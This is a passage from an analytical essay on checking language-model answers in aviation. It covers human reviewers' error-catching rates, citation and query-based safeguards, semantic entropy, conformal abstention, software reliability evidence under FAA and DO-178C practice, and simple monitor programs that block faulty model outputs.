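The table treats the two percentages as independent, but they probably aren't. As errors become rarer, people have less reason to look for them. If each check takes five minutes, 1,000 checks take 83 hours. At an error rate of 2%, a checker who catches 60% of errors spends about 7 hours per error caught. At 0.5%, the time rises to about 28 hours per error, and few supervisors would pay for that much checking.

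As wrong answers become rarer, false alarms also make up a larger share of the checker's doubts. Suppose someone checks 1,000 answers and doubts 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. If 10% of the answers are wrong, 60 of the checker's 105 doubts are justified. If 2% are wrong, 12 of 61 are justified, and if 0.5% are wrong, about 3 of 53 are. Someone whose doubts nearly always prove unfounded will probably stop acting on them. A long run of correct answers also builds trust, which is why the mammogram study began with ten.

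A more accurate model may therefore reduce the errors that people miss by less than its lower error rate suggests. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1% but the checker's catch rate drops from 60% to 20%, the checker still misses 8 errors in every 1,000 answers. Nobody has shown that catch rates fall this far, and the error rates in the experiments described here were too high to test it. The advice was wrong in 3 of 6 cases for the physicians and 12 of 40 for the radiologists, and the students' aid failed on 12 of 100 events. People who use an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time may well catch a smaller share of its errors than these participants did.

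A second checker would cut the 8 errors to about 3 if that person also caught 60%, independently of the first. But two people who start by reading the same explanation are likely to miss the same things, and the two-person crews in the flight experiments did no better than people working alone.

An overall catch rate also hides large differences between types of error. Suppose 10 of the 20 wrong answers misreport a notice the assistant cites, and the other 10 leave out notices it never retrieved. A checker who catches 95% of the first type and 25% of the second catches 60% overall. Of the 8 errors that get through, 7 or 8 will be answers with missing notices.

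## Technical methods for making answers checkable

A technical fix is most useful if it catches answers that leave out relevant notices, since people catch few of those. Many of the methods that builders add to assistants catch other errors instead. ChatATC's answer about the longest delay at San Francisco is a good test for each method. Even if the notice of 16 February 2009 does give 784 minutes, as ChatATC answered, the answer is wrong because another notice gives 1,444.

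### Links to source records

The simplest method is to attach a link to every claim. Software numbers the passages it gives the model, the model writes the matching number after each statement, and the interface turns that number into a link to the record. An invented record is easy to catch because its link leads nowhere, and a reader can catch a misreported delay with one click. In the San Francisco case, the link opens a notice of a 784-minute delay. The notice proves that the delay is real but not that it is the longest, yet a manager who reads it may well trust the answer more.

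Links are also less reliable than they look. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared 761,495 cited statements from ten models with web search against the pages cited. They found that 30.6% of the citations distorted their source, with rates from 12.3% to 44.9% depending on the model. Most statements were either fully supported by the cited page or not supported at all. Another model judged the citations, although it agreed well with human annotators on a sample. Web pages are longer and messier than delay notices, so an assistant that cites notices would probably do better.

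Software can correct some faulty citations. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a test on scientific questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 out of 1 for how well the cited text supported its answers, while a pipeline that corrects citations scored 0.758. GPT-5.5 still did better on the official leaderboard, because it answered mostly from what it had learned in training. Answering from training can work for questions about published science, but not for questions about an airline's private maintenance log.

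A correct answer can carry links that do not support it, as *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes, and a wrong answer can carry the right links. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, put 7,405 questions to a small model with 3 billion parameters. Each question required facts from more than one document. The model scored 71.6% for citing the right documents but got only 53.5% of the answers right. (Some of the "wrong" answers may only have been worded differently from the answer key.)

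Faizan and Alharthi also tested whether a cited document had influenced the answer, by removing one document at a time and asking the question again. In their worked example, one of the cited documents made little difference, while seven uncited ones changed the output. The threshold for "influential" was relative to the other documents, so some would have passed it even if their effects were small. With ten documents the test takes 11 runs per question, and the researchers switched it off for the full set.

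### Links in two aviation systems

Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, built an assistant for people who prepare or review applications to fly drones. They divided the European rules into passages by hand, one for each article or piece of guidance, so that no rule would be separated from its conditions. The model may use only the retrieved passages and must cite them. The system stores the full prompt for each answer so that a reviewer can see what text the model was given.

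When questions used the wording of the rules, the search always put the right passage first, but only half of the answers were fully supported by their citations. When Immordino and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, the share of fully supported answers fell to a quarter. The samples are tiny. The paper describes 15 questions about five passages, but its percentages fit 12 questions about four, in which case "half" means two answers out of four. The paper also reports no tests with outside users. The results are still a useful warning that a model given the right passage and strict instructions to cite it may not do so.

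A link can also lead to a record that was never a source. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) have a model invent accident scenarios, in the style of NASA's incident reports, for safety analysts to consider. Each scenario links to the most similar real reports, but these come from a set the researchers withheld from the model, so the links show only that the scenario resembles real incidents. An analyst can use them to judge whether a scenario is far-fetched, but not to check a claim about what happened.

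Each scenario also has a plausibility score, which counts how many combinations of its causes have appeared in past reports with the same outcome. Suppose that in one scenario, icing and fatigue cause a diversion. If some past diversions involved icing and others involved fatigue, but none involved both, the scenario gets 1 point for the single causes and 0 for the pair, out of a possible 2. One past case counts as much as a thousand, so the score doesn't measure how likely the scenario is. The researchers measured realism by similarity to past reports, and no outside experts rated the scenarios.

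### Figures copied by software

A model that writes a figure such as "784" can miscopy it or produce a number from its training instead. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) describes an extreme case. After further training on financial text, one model put "USD 3.3 billion" into 37% of its outputs, whatever the input was, which the original model never did. If an airline trained a model on its old delay reports, the model might repeat delays from those reports in new answers.

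The remedy is to stop the model from writing figures at all. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, had models write a placeholder wherever a value belonged, along these lines:

```
The longest delay was {notice_2009_02_16.max_delay} minutes.
```

The model writes a placeholder that names a data field, and software replaces it with the field's value. The user can hover over the number to see its source. If the model names a field that does not exist, the text reads "undefined", so the user can see an invented record that might otherwise go unnoticed. A placeholder can also contain a calculation, such as the sum of two fields, so the software does the arithmetic too.

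In a test on summaries of basketball games, which are full of similar numbers, more than 99% of the placeholders pointed to the right field. Adding links by searching the finished text for matching values was right only 35 to 46% of the time, because the same number often appears in several fields.

Sixty people then looked for errors in summaries with and without the links. The links cut the average checking time by 20%, but people were no more likely to find the errors. This is disappointing, because the planted errors were placeholders that pointed to the wrong field, and hovering over the number should reveal that. MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* likewise warns that a model could cite the wrong variable without the checker noticing.

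Builders can also check figures after the model has written them. *Nomad* (2026) describes a simple program, with no language model, that extracts every number from a report and looks for it in the cited sources. A number that the program can't find may be invented, or it may be a correct total that appears in no single source. The check is much weaker if the program searches a large collection, since 500 delay notices probably contain almost every number below 100.

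Both methods would pass the San Francisco answer, because the 784 is in the notice and software would copy it correctly. The mistake is in the words "the longest delay was", which the model wrote itself.

### Approved queries and agreed definitions

To get the longest delay right, the system has to search every record and use the right meaning of "program". Builders can arrange this by having specialists write and check the queries in advance. The model then only chooses a query and fills in the blanks:

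```sql
SELECT MAX(final_max_delay) FROM programs_that_ran
WHERE airport = :airport
  AND local_start_date BETWEEN :first_day AND :last_day;
```

The names with colons are the blanks. The specialists have prepared the table `programs_that_ran`, which has one row for each program that actually held flights, listing its final maximum delay and its starting date in local time. For the invented Newark notices, this query returns the correct 150 minutes instead of 210. For San Francisco it returns 1,444, provided that notice is in the database and its program ran.

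The interface can then describe the answer in words a traffic manager understands, such as "longest delay in programs that held flights, San Francisco, February 2000 to November 2023". Software writes this description from the chosen query and the values filled into its blanks, so it matches what the database did. The manager can notice a wrong airport or date without knowing SQL.

This replaces a check on every answer with one check on the query. If two specialists each spend two hours reviewing a query that staff use 2,000 times a year, the review takes four hours. Spending two minutes checking a newly generated query each time would take about 67 hours. But a mistake in an approved query affects every answer until someone finds it, though one correction then fixes them all. Specialists make such mistakes, as the faulty benchmark answer keys showed.

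There is little evidence on how much approved queries reduce errors in operational settings, but two results suggest they help. Liao and colleagues gave an agent the company's rules in short notes, and it still wrote a correct query only 20% of the time. This suggests that a rule is safer inside a checked query than in the model's instructions. Mascia and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the causes in their hazard scenarios. When a language model chose them, 13% of the outputs were invalid, for instance because they contained categories that don't exist. When a conventional search program chose the causes and the model wrote only the story, none were invalid. Valid outputs can still be wrong, but taking the choice away from the model rules out some mistakes.

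A library of approved queries never covers every question. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues make a similar point about hand-written text templates, which can rule out hallucination but take a lot of work and suit only one field. When no approved query fits, the assistant can decline or write a new one. If it writes one, the interface has to make clear that the query hasn't been approved, or users will trust it as much as the approved ones.

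### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network of entities, such as accidents, aircraft, manufacturers and airports, connected by named links such as "occurred at" or "manufactured by". It is most useful for questions that require following several links, such as which airlines have had the same part fail on different types of aircraft. The language model translates the question into a graph query, and the database returns every match.

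In *Building Trust in the Skies*, Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues (2026) built one from 68,681 US accident records dated 1990 to 2025. Llama 3, an open model, writes the queries, and users see each query next to its answer. The paper claims better accuracy than a language model alone but gives no accuracy figures and reports no tests with outside users. It states that the model can write valid queries that are "semantically incomplete" when a question needs several steps.

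One of the paper's screenshots shows why displaying the query is useful. A user asks for two accidents with Boeing aircraft at Los Angeles. The query filters for Boeing and the airport's code, and the database returns two accidents. But the returned rows have no manufacturer column and an empty location column, so the model that writes the answer replies that there is no information about Boeing flights there. A user who could read the query would catch the error, but most intended users of such a tool could not read it.

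The graph's size also raises doubt about whether it connects accidents to one another. The researchers report 205,922 entities and 137,241 links. Any network must have at least as many separate pieces as its entities minus its links, which here is 68,681, exactly the number of accident records. Most likely, each accident is a separate cluster with its own copy of "Boeing". According to the paper, the software only suggests which duplicate names to merge and leaves the merging to people. If nobody has merged them, users can't trace a pattern from one accident to another, and the graph offers little that an ordinary table would not.

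For the San Francisco question, a graph works as well as a database and has the same weak points. A graph built from free text has one more, because a model or other software must first extract the links and may get them wrong. In Nanyonga and colleagues' test, the better of two small models scored only 35% on this task.

Iyengar and colleagues also state that language models specialised for a field hallucinate in 15 to 25% of their answers to technical questions. They cite a 2024 article by Miller and Zhao in *Safety Science*, but searches by title, author and article number do not find it, so the range can't be used as evidence about aviation. A traceable figure comes from *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), which found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 real exchanges with 25 models. The rate was 60% for questions about numbers and about dates. These were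 general conversations, so the figures can't be used as a rate for aviation either.

### Asking several times

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers to the same question. Software can use this by asking, say, ten times and measuring how much the answers vary. Comparing the exact words would be misleading, since "150 minutes" and "two and a half hours" are the same answer. The usual solution is to have a model group the answers by meaning and then calculate the semantic entropy,

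H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten agree, H is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, H is about 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. The system can flag or withhold any answer with a high value.

Comparing repeated answers to the same question works best for catching invented facts, because a model with no record of a delay will probably give several different numbers. It also helps detect unclear questions when the model writes database queries. If ten queries for the number of programs at Newark return 12, 5 and 3, the question probably has more than one meaning, and the assistant can ask the manager which one they want.

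Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. If the search returns the same four San Francisco notices every time and 784 is the largest delay in them, all ten answers will be 784 and the entropy will be zero. The answers will also agree if the model misreads an abbreviation the same way each time.

Immordino and colleagues' drone assistant was more consistent than it was correct. It assigns categories to a planned flight, such as its air risk, and the researchers ran each case ten times. The air-risk category matched across 96.7% of the runs, but the majority answer was correct only 80.3% of the time. For the likely regulatory route, the figures were 83.3% and 66.6%. The exact values are doubtful because the paper reports five test cases, which could only produce accuracies in multiples of 20%. With Kalai and colleagues' two-answer check, GPT-5 still gave 14 wrong answers per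 100 questions.

### A second model as reviewer

Another option is to give each claim and its cited record to a second model, which judges whether the record supports the claim. A person does the same check after clicking a link, and a model can do it for every sentence. The judge in Seo and colleagues' study agreed well with the majority view of three people, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.79 and 0.88 across five tasks (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Immordino and colleagues list a reviewer of this kind as a future addition to their assistant.

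A reviewing model that sees only the cited notice will approve the figure of 784 minutes. To catch the error, it needs access to the whole database, like the agent that Jin and colleagues used to find faulty SQL answers by running its own test queries. Even with that access, it can make the same mistake as the first model. For example, if both models treat "program" as meaning "notice", both will answer 12.

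Reviewing models also tend to catch the errors that people would have caught anyway. In the earlier example, half of the 20 wrong answers were misreports and half were omissions, and about 8 of the 20 got past the person checking. If a reviewing model stops 9 of the 10 misreports before the person sees them, the number of wrong answers that get past the person falls only to about 7.6. This saves the person some work, which is worthwhile, but makes the decisions hardly any safer.

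### Abstaining to meet an error target

All of these signals can help determine whether the model should answer. Telling a model to answer only above a certain confidence relies on the model's own estimate of its confidence. A builder can instead set the threshold from measured results with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied to language models in 2024.

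The builder collects n questions with known answers and records the system's answer to each one, along with a confidence score, such as how often repeated answers agreed. Raising the threshold makes the system decline more questions and so give fewer wrong answers. If k is the number of wrong answers that remain, the builder chooses the lowest threshold at which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target

With 499 test questions and a target of 2%, k can be at most 9. On average, no more than 2% of future questions will then get a wrong answer, whatever model the system uses and however poor its confidence score is. With a poor score, the system has to decline more often. Stricter targets need more test questions, and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999, even if the system gets none of them wrong.

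The guarantee limits wrong answers to 2% of all questions, including those the system declines, so a system that declines half of its questions could be wrong in 4% of the answers that people see. The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the test questions, and a new airport or a change in how staff fill in the notices could break it. It also depends on the answer key being correct.

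Averaging hides the errors that matter most here. Suppose 5% of questions ask for a maximum, and the system gets 40% of those wrong and makes no other mistakes. Its overall error rate of 2% meets the target. A manager who asks for the longest delay still has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer, and if repeated answers agree, the system won't decline to answer. Setting a separate target for each type of question would fix this, but each type would need its own test set.

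### Which questions are now cheap to verify

The person's remaining work depends on the type of question. The times below are rough estimates for a well-built assistant.

| Question | What the person checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One fact from one record | The linked record | Seconds |
| A count, average or maximum from an approved query | The description, airport and dates | Under a minute |
| A count, average or maximum from a new query | The query itself, which takes knowledge of SQL and of the data | Minutes |
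| A count or a "none" from free-text reports | A sample of the reports that the model rejected | Hours |
| Why something happened, or what is typical | The reports themselves, with an expert's judgement | Hours or more |

The biggest improvement is in the second row, where the manager reads one line instead of hundreds of notices. This works only if someone has checked that the query is right and the table is complete, and if the records have proper columns. Delay notices have them, but many maintenance logs don't.

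Answers drawn from free text still take a lot of work to check. Suppose a model reads 100,000 incident reports and finds no false terrain warnings at an airport. An analyst who reads 300 of them at random and also finds none can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the reports describe such a warning. But that could still leave almost 1,000 reports that the model missed, and a safety analyst who asks such a question would want to know about even one.

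## The evidence required for a safety-critical role

A test of an assistant has the same limitation as the analyst's sample of 300 reports, because a run without errors shows only that errors are fairly rare. This matters a great deal to the argument for keeping language models out of safety-critical roles. That argument has four premises:

1. Language-model assistants give some wrong answers.
2. The people who use the answers miss some of the errors.
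3. A safety-critical function needs a demonstrated, very low rate of undetected failure.
4. Nobody has demonstrated such a rate for a language-model assistant.

If all four premises are true, these assistants should stay out of safety-critical functions until someone shows they are safe enough. This doesn't imply that they are dangerous. The conclusion needs only two of the premises, that safety must be demonstrated and that it hasn't been. The premises about errors rule out two easy replies, that the model is always right and that its users catch every mistake.

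### Errors on easy questions

The best models now make few mistakes on simple questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can solve in about a minute, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in 136 groups of four very similar tasks, and each model tried every prompt six times. The five best models got 96 to 98% of single attempts right. When the researchers required four correct attempts at each of a group's four prompts, 16 in all, their average fell to 85.8%.

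GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly 97.8% of the time. If its errors were random, it would get every answer right in only about 70% of groups of 16 answers (0.978 to the power of 16). It did so in 92.4% of the groups, because its errors were concentrated in a few prompts that it nearly always got wrong. Giving it four tries at a prompt instead of one raised its success rate only to 97.9%. An assistant that asks such a model the same question several times and compares the answers would catch very few of these errors.

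Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary questions. Most of the wrong answers also involved pictures, which a question about delay notices would not. On text alone, the nine best models met the 16-answer standard for 83 to 97% of groups. The kind of mistake does carry over to operational data. In about 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, and a manager would have trouble noticing such an error in a count of delay programs.

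People who check the answers catch some of the errors, but in the earlier example they missed 8 errors in every 1,000 answers. At one question an hour, that is 8 undetected errors per 1,000 hours. Whether this rate is tolerable depends on how much harm an undetected error can cause.

### How aviation grades failures

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, sorts failures into five classes by the severity of their effects and gives a maximum probability for each.

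| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

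The one-in-a-billion figure comes from dividing up an overall target. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, all of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each one's share is one in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of suffering a given failure in 30 years. The target is less extreme than it sounds because an aircraft has many systems that could fail in this way.

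The FAA requires that a system meet the numerical target and that no single failure lead to a catastrophe. It treats calculated probabilities as an aid to engineering judgement, not a substitute for it.

These limits apply to equipment on aircraft, not to a traffic manager's assistant on the ground, but they give a sense of scale. Eight undetected errors per 1,000 hours is 8 million times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Most wrong answers would do no physical harm. But if a wrong answer from an assistant could bring down an aircraft, other safeguards would have to stop all but one in 8 million of the errors its users missed.

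### A wrong reading and a blank screen

Misleading information is often worse than none because people have no reason to suspect a failure. A pilot whose fuel gauge goes blank knows it has failed, and can estimate the remaining fuel from the time in the air or land early. The pilot has no reason to do either if the gauge shows half a tank when the tank is nearly empty. Littlewood and Strigini think that in air traffic control, rare, long outages are probably less dangerous than certain kinds of incorrect output. The FAA asks aircraft designers to consider undetected failures, the warnings a crew would get, and the crew's ability to notice a fault.

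Some familiar reliability targets limit only how long a system is unavailable, so a system could meet them and still display wrong information all year. For example, according to Littlewood and Strigini, one of the key computer systems in an FAA modernisation programme could be unavailable for no more than 3 seconds a year.

A language model that declines to answer is the equivalent of a blank screen. Kelly and colleagues recorded 5,823 failed attempts at easy questions across 18 models, and 95% of them were wrong answers, which are more dangerous than no answer. In the rest, the model gave no answer, mostly because the provider's safety filter blocked it or the model ran out of space.

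### How airborne software gets approved

Engineers can measure how quickly hardware wears out, but software doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software faults are present from the start and cause a failure only when a particular input reaches one of them. Aviation therefore relies largely on checking how developers build the software, an approach the FAA calls development assurance.

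The usual standard for software on aircraft is DO-178C. It assigns a level from A to E according to the worst failure the software could contribute to, with A for catastrophic failures and E for those with no safety effect. At level A, developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also have to trace the code back to the requirements, to confirm that every part of it serves one. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. For an alarm that should sound when the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and the landing gear is up, one pair of tests changes only the height and another changes only the gear.

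None of this produces a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that methods of predicting software reliability from development data did not give trustworthy results. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe the position of the previous version, DO-178B, more critically. In their paraphrase, the industry requires a very low failure probability, cannot prove that software achieves it, and so adopts some other, insufficient method.

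It seems unfair to demand a failure rate of one in a billion from a language model if nobody has demonstrated that rate for the software that already flies aircraft. This is a real difficulty for the argument. In a 2025 workshop talk, Strigini recalled that Littlewood began asking in the 1980s how Airbus had gone from requiring this rate of its flight controls to claiming that they met it. Strigini also acknowledged that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe.

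The premise is therefore too strong. In practice, aviation has required strong evidence of some kind, which for conventional software means detailed requirements, traceable code, simple designs and small changes to earlier products that have flown for years. Even that evidence has limits, and the National Academies warn that an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software. A language model has hardly any of this evidence. The program that runs a model is fairly short and could probably pass a code review. But the model's behaviour also depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can trace one of those numbers to a requirement, so the answer about Newark could be wrong even if every line of the program were correct.

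### What error-free tests can show

Without evidence from the design, a builder has to rely on testing. If an assistant gives a wrong answer with probability p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has an error rate of p, the probability that it answers n independent questions without error is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no errors in n such questions can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 correct answers, this upper limit is 0.3%. A single error in the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

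The same rule, applied to hours of operation, requires 3,000 hours without a failure to support the limit for minor failures, and 300,000 hours, or 34 years, for major ones. Supporting a limit of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running many copies at once doesn't help enough, since even 10,000 of them would take 34 years. Butler and Finelli considered a limit ten times stricter, one failure in a billion 10-hour flights, and found that testers running 10,000 copies continuously would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure.

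Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of belief. Suppose someone with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. Someone who claims a million failure-free hours on the basis of a 1,000-hour test must have largely believed the claim before the test.

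Fixing faults and extrapolating from the improvement is unlikely to save enough time, because later faults are rarer and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which removing six bugs from a program cut its failure rate to about 0.08% of inputs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

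Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could establish even ultra-high reliability for a system that receives inputs rarely in use but answers quickly in a test. This exception suits language-model assistants rather well. A flight control computer processes ten or more inputs a second, whereas a traffic manager may ask an assistant one question an hour. At that rate, 3 billion hours of use means 3 billion questions, which 1,000 copies of a model could answer in about ten weeks if each copy took two seconds per question.

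Someone then has to decide whether the answers are right. At 20 seconds each, checking 3 billion answers by hand would take more than 8,000 working years. Software could compare them with an answer key, but the key would have to meet about the same reliability target, and specialists' answer keys for database questions have contained many mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini likewise noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests practical, so the main doubt had become whether the test equipment and its answers could be trusted.

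Measuring software reliability can still be useful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Littlewood and Strigini also deny that their work set a fixed limit for all software, because the evidence engineers can obtain for a small protection system is very different from what they can obtain for a national air traffic network.

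### New models and unusual days

A test result applies only to the system tested, and language models change quickly. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their prompts in late July 2026, and developers released 16 of the 18 models in their main results after that. Google also retired Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the researchers had used in preparing the prompts, and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An airline with an assistant built on the older model could have ended up using a model it had never tested.

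Reliability also depends on the reasoning effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon met the 16-answer standard on 97.5% of mathematical and rule-following groups at high effort but only 55.1% at low effort. An administrator who lowers the effort to save money is effectively installing a different, less reliable assistant.

A new version is usually better on average, but that isn't enough for a safety claim. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. The only direct way to rule this out is another long run without failures. If a new model arrives every few months, most of the record of failure-free operation has to be built up again each time.

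The test questions also have to resemble the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than another because people use it differently, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one setting to another. Most of a traffic manager's days are routine, so most questions in a realistic test would be routine too. During a severe snowstorm, the manager asks unusual questions about rare events, and a wrong answer probably matters more than on a quiet day. A test with 1,000 typical questions might contain only a handful of these unusual questions.

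### Language models and controllers' messages

Three 2026 papers tested language models on work much closer to the safety-critical side of air traffic.

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 real radio messages between pilots and ground controllers at Singapore's Changi Airport. The models had to identify each message's purpose and its critical details, which for an instruction to hold were the aircraft's callsign and the point where it had to stop. Under a rule that gives credit only if all of these are right, GPT-5.1 scored highest of 11 models, at 42%, and the others scored between 9% and 26%. The better models nearly always got callsigns right, but many had trouble with runways.

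Those scores came from clean written transcripts. When speech recognition software produced the transcripts, the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, fell from 16% to zero. A stronger model would probably have scored higher despite the garbled words, but the researchers tested only this one.

In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, a larger follow-up, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) had 40 controllers in three countries rate how serious different misunderstandings would be. The researchers then built a score that drops sharply when a model gets a critical detail wrong. If a model reads "descend flight level 240" as 250, a weighted average still gives it 0.68 out of 1 because the callsign and other details are right, while the new score gives it 0.02. The new score agreed better with controllers' own ratings of the outputs, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.44 for a standard accuracy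 measure.

GPT-5.4 did best without special preparation, getting everything critical right in 44% of 500 messages. It didn't necessarily misunderstand the other 56%, since some outputs contained the correct heading but put it in the wrong field. Giving another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rules and some worked examples raised its strict score from 41% to 61%, so unfamiliarity with the task explains part of the failure.

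Chang, Pham and colleagues also tested whether models detect errors when a pilot repeats an instruction back. They wrote 1,000 of these readbacks, 700 of them with errors. A program that rejected every readback would have scored 70%, and six models without special preparation scored between 71% and 79%. Further training raised the best result to 94.6%, a large improvement that still leaves about one wrong judgement in 18.

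*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* had nine models play the controller, replying to the pilot's side of a recorded flight over San Francisco Bay. Another model rated their replies at about 4.1 out of 5 for callsigns and for brevity but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction. A human expert scored a sample about a point higher but also rated correctness lowest. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the models had no radar picture and therefore no information about other traffic. But their replies still sounded right, and the paper warns that listeners use fluency to decide how carefully to check. It recommends keeping current models outside the control loop but allows that they could draft routine messages or help with training.

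Newer models would almost certainly score higher on all these tests, so 42% and 44% don't show the limit of the technology. The small size of the tests is a more lasting problem. The 1,000 messages from Changi cover about 1.2 hours of radio communication. Even if a model understood every one, that result would still be consistent with three misread messages in the next 1.2 hours.

### Comparing the assistant with people

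People make mistakes too, and a safety rule that excludes an assistant that makes fewer may lead to more deaths. Littlewood and Strigini accept this reasoning for robotic surgery, where a moderately reliable robot might reduce the risk because human surgeons fail fairly often. In Kelly and colleagues' test, individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the final set of original prompts, and the best models scored higher than that on the full set.

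Judging the assistant against people also makes the evidence far easier to gather. If a manager searching by hand gets one answer in 100 wrong, 300 correct answers in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the assistant makes fewer errors. This seems a sensible standard for planning and searching records, and an organisation that applied it might adopt an assistant sooner than one that insisted on near-perfection.

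It is harder to apply to controllers. A controller's mistake does not necessarily cause an accident, because pilots read instructions back, colleagues listen in and alarms sound. One would have to compare the whole system, including these safeguards, with and without the model. The safeguards developed around human mistakes, and Kelly and colleagues found that people and models tend to fail on different things. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects in pictures, which people found easy. A person and a model working together may therefore catch more mistakes than either would alone, but a safeguard designed for human mistakes may miss a model's.

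Copies of a model also share its faults, so fifty copies of one assistant may well make the same mistake on the same day, which fifty managers would seldom do. Using different models reduces this risk less than one would hope. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, though most of them solved the other three.

The comparison also needs a measured human error rate on the same task. Chang, Guleria and colleagues do not report how controllers would score on the Changi messages, so their results don't show whether a model would do better or worse than a person.

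### A simple program that checks the model

Engineers can also use an unreliable component by putting a simple, reliable one after it. Suppose a language model drafts a taxi route for an aircraft. A small conventional program, called a monitor, checks that each taxiway connects to the next and that the route does not cross a runway without permission. If the route fails, the monitor blocks it, and the controller sees no suggestion instead of a misleading one.

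The monitor's value depends on whether it fails when the model does. Separately written programs tend not to fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. Engineers have long hoped for independence because two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses would then fail together only once in a million. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at very low failure rates.

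A very simple monitor offers a way around this, which Littlewood and Strigini mention in their 2011 paper and which Littlewood developed with John Rushby. A small enough program may have no faults at all, and in that case it works on hard inputs as well as easy ones. The chance of an undetected error is then at most

chance that the model is wrong × chance that the monitor has any fault

If the model is wrong 1% of the time and engineers put the chance of a fault in the monitor at 1 in 10,000, multiplying the two gives a one in a million chance of both happening together. The multiplication is sound as long as the two estimates don't depend on each other. But the 1 in 10,000 is a judgement about the quality of the monitor's design, and testing alone can't confirm it.

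Monitoring the language model during operation is the best reply to the argument for confining it to non-safety-critical use, because it does not require proof that the model is reliable. It also fits the FAA's rule against single failures that lead to catastrophes, as long as the model and the monitor do not depend on the same faulty data. Chang, Pham and colleagues list such monitoring among the safeguards that future systems need, along with abstention, independent cross-checks and human review.

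However, the monitor only limits the errors it checks for. If it only checks that a runway exists, it will pass an instruction that names the wrong existing runway. It works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as with a taxi route. For questions about records, checking is often no easier. A monitor that checks San Francisco's longest delay has to search all the notices, which gives the manager the right answer without the model. Nobody knows how to write a simple monitor that checks a summary of what usually goes wrong in a hundred incident reports.

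### Less severe functions

The FAA's scale already allows systems that nobody can prove reliable. For passenger entertainment, the FAA mainly wants manufacturers to show that the equipment cannot start a fire, shock someone or interfere with other systems. It leaves the airline responsible for whether the entertainment works. For minor failures, manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability, because the FAA accepts common industry practice as sufficient.

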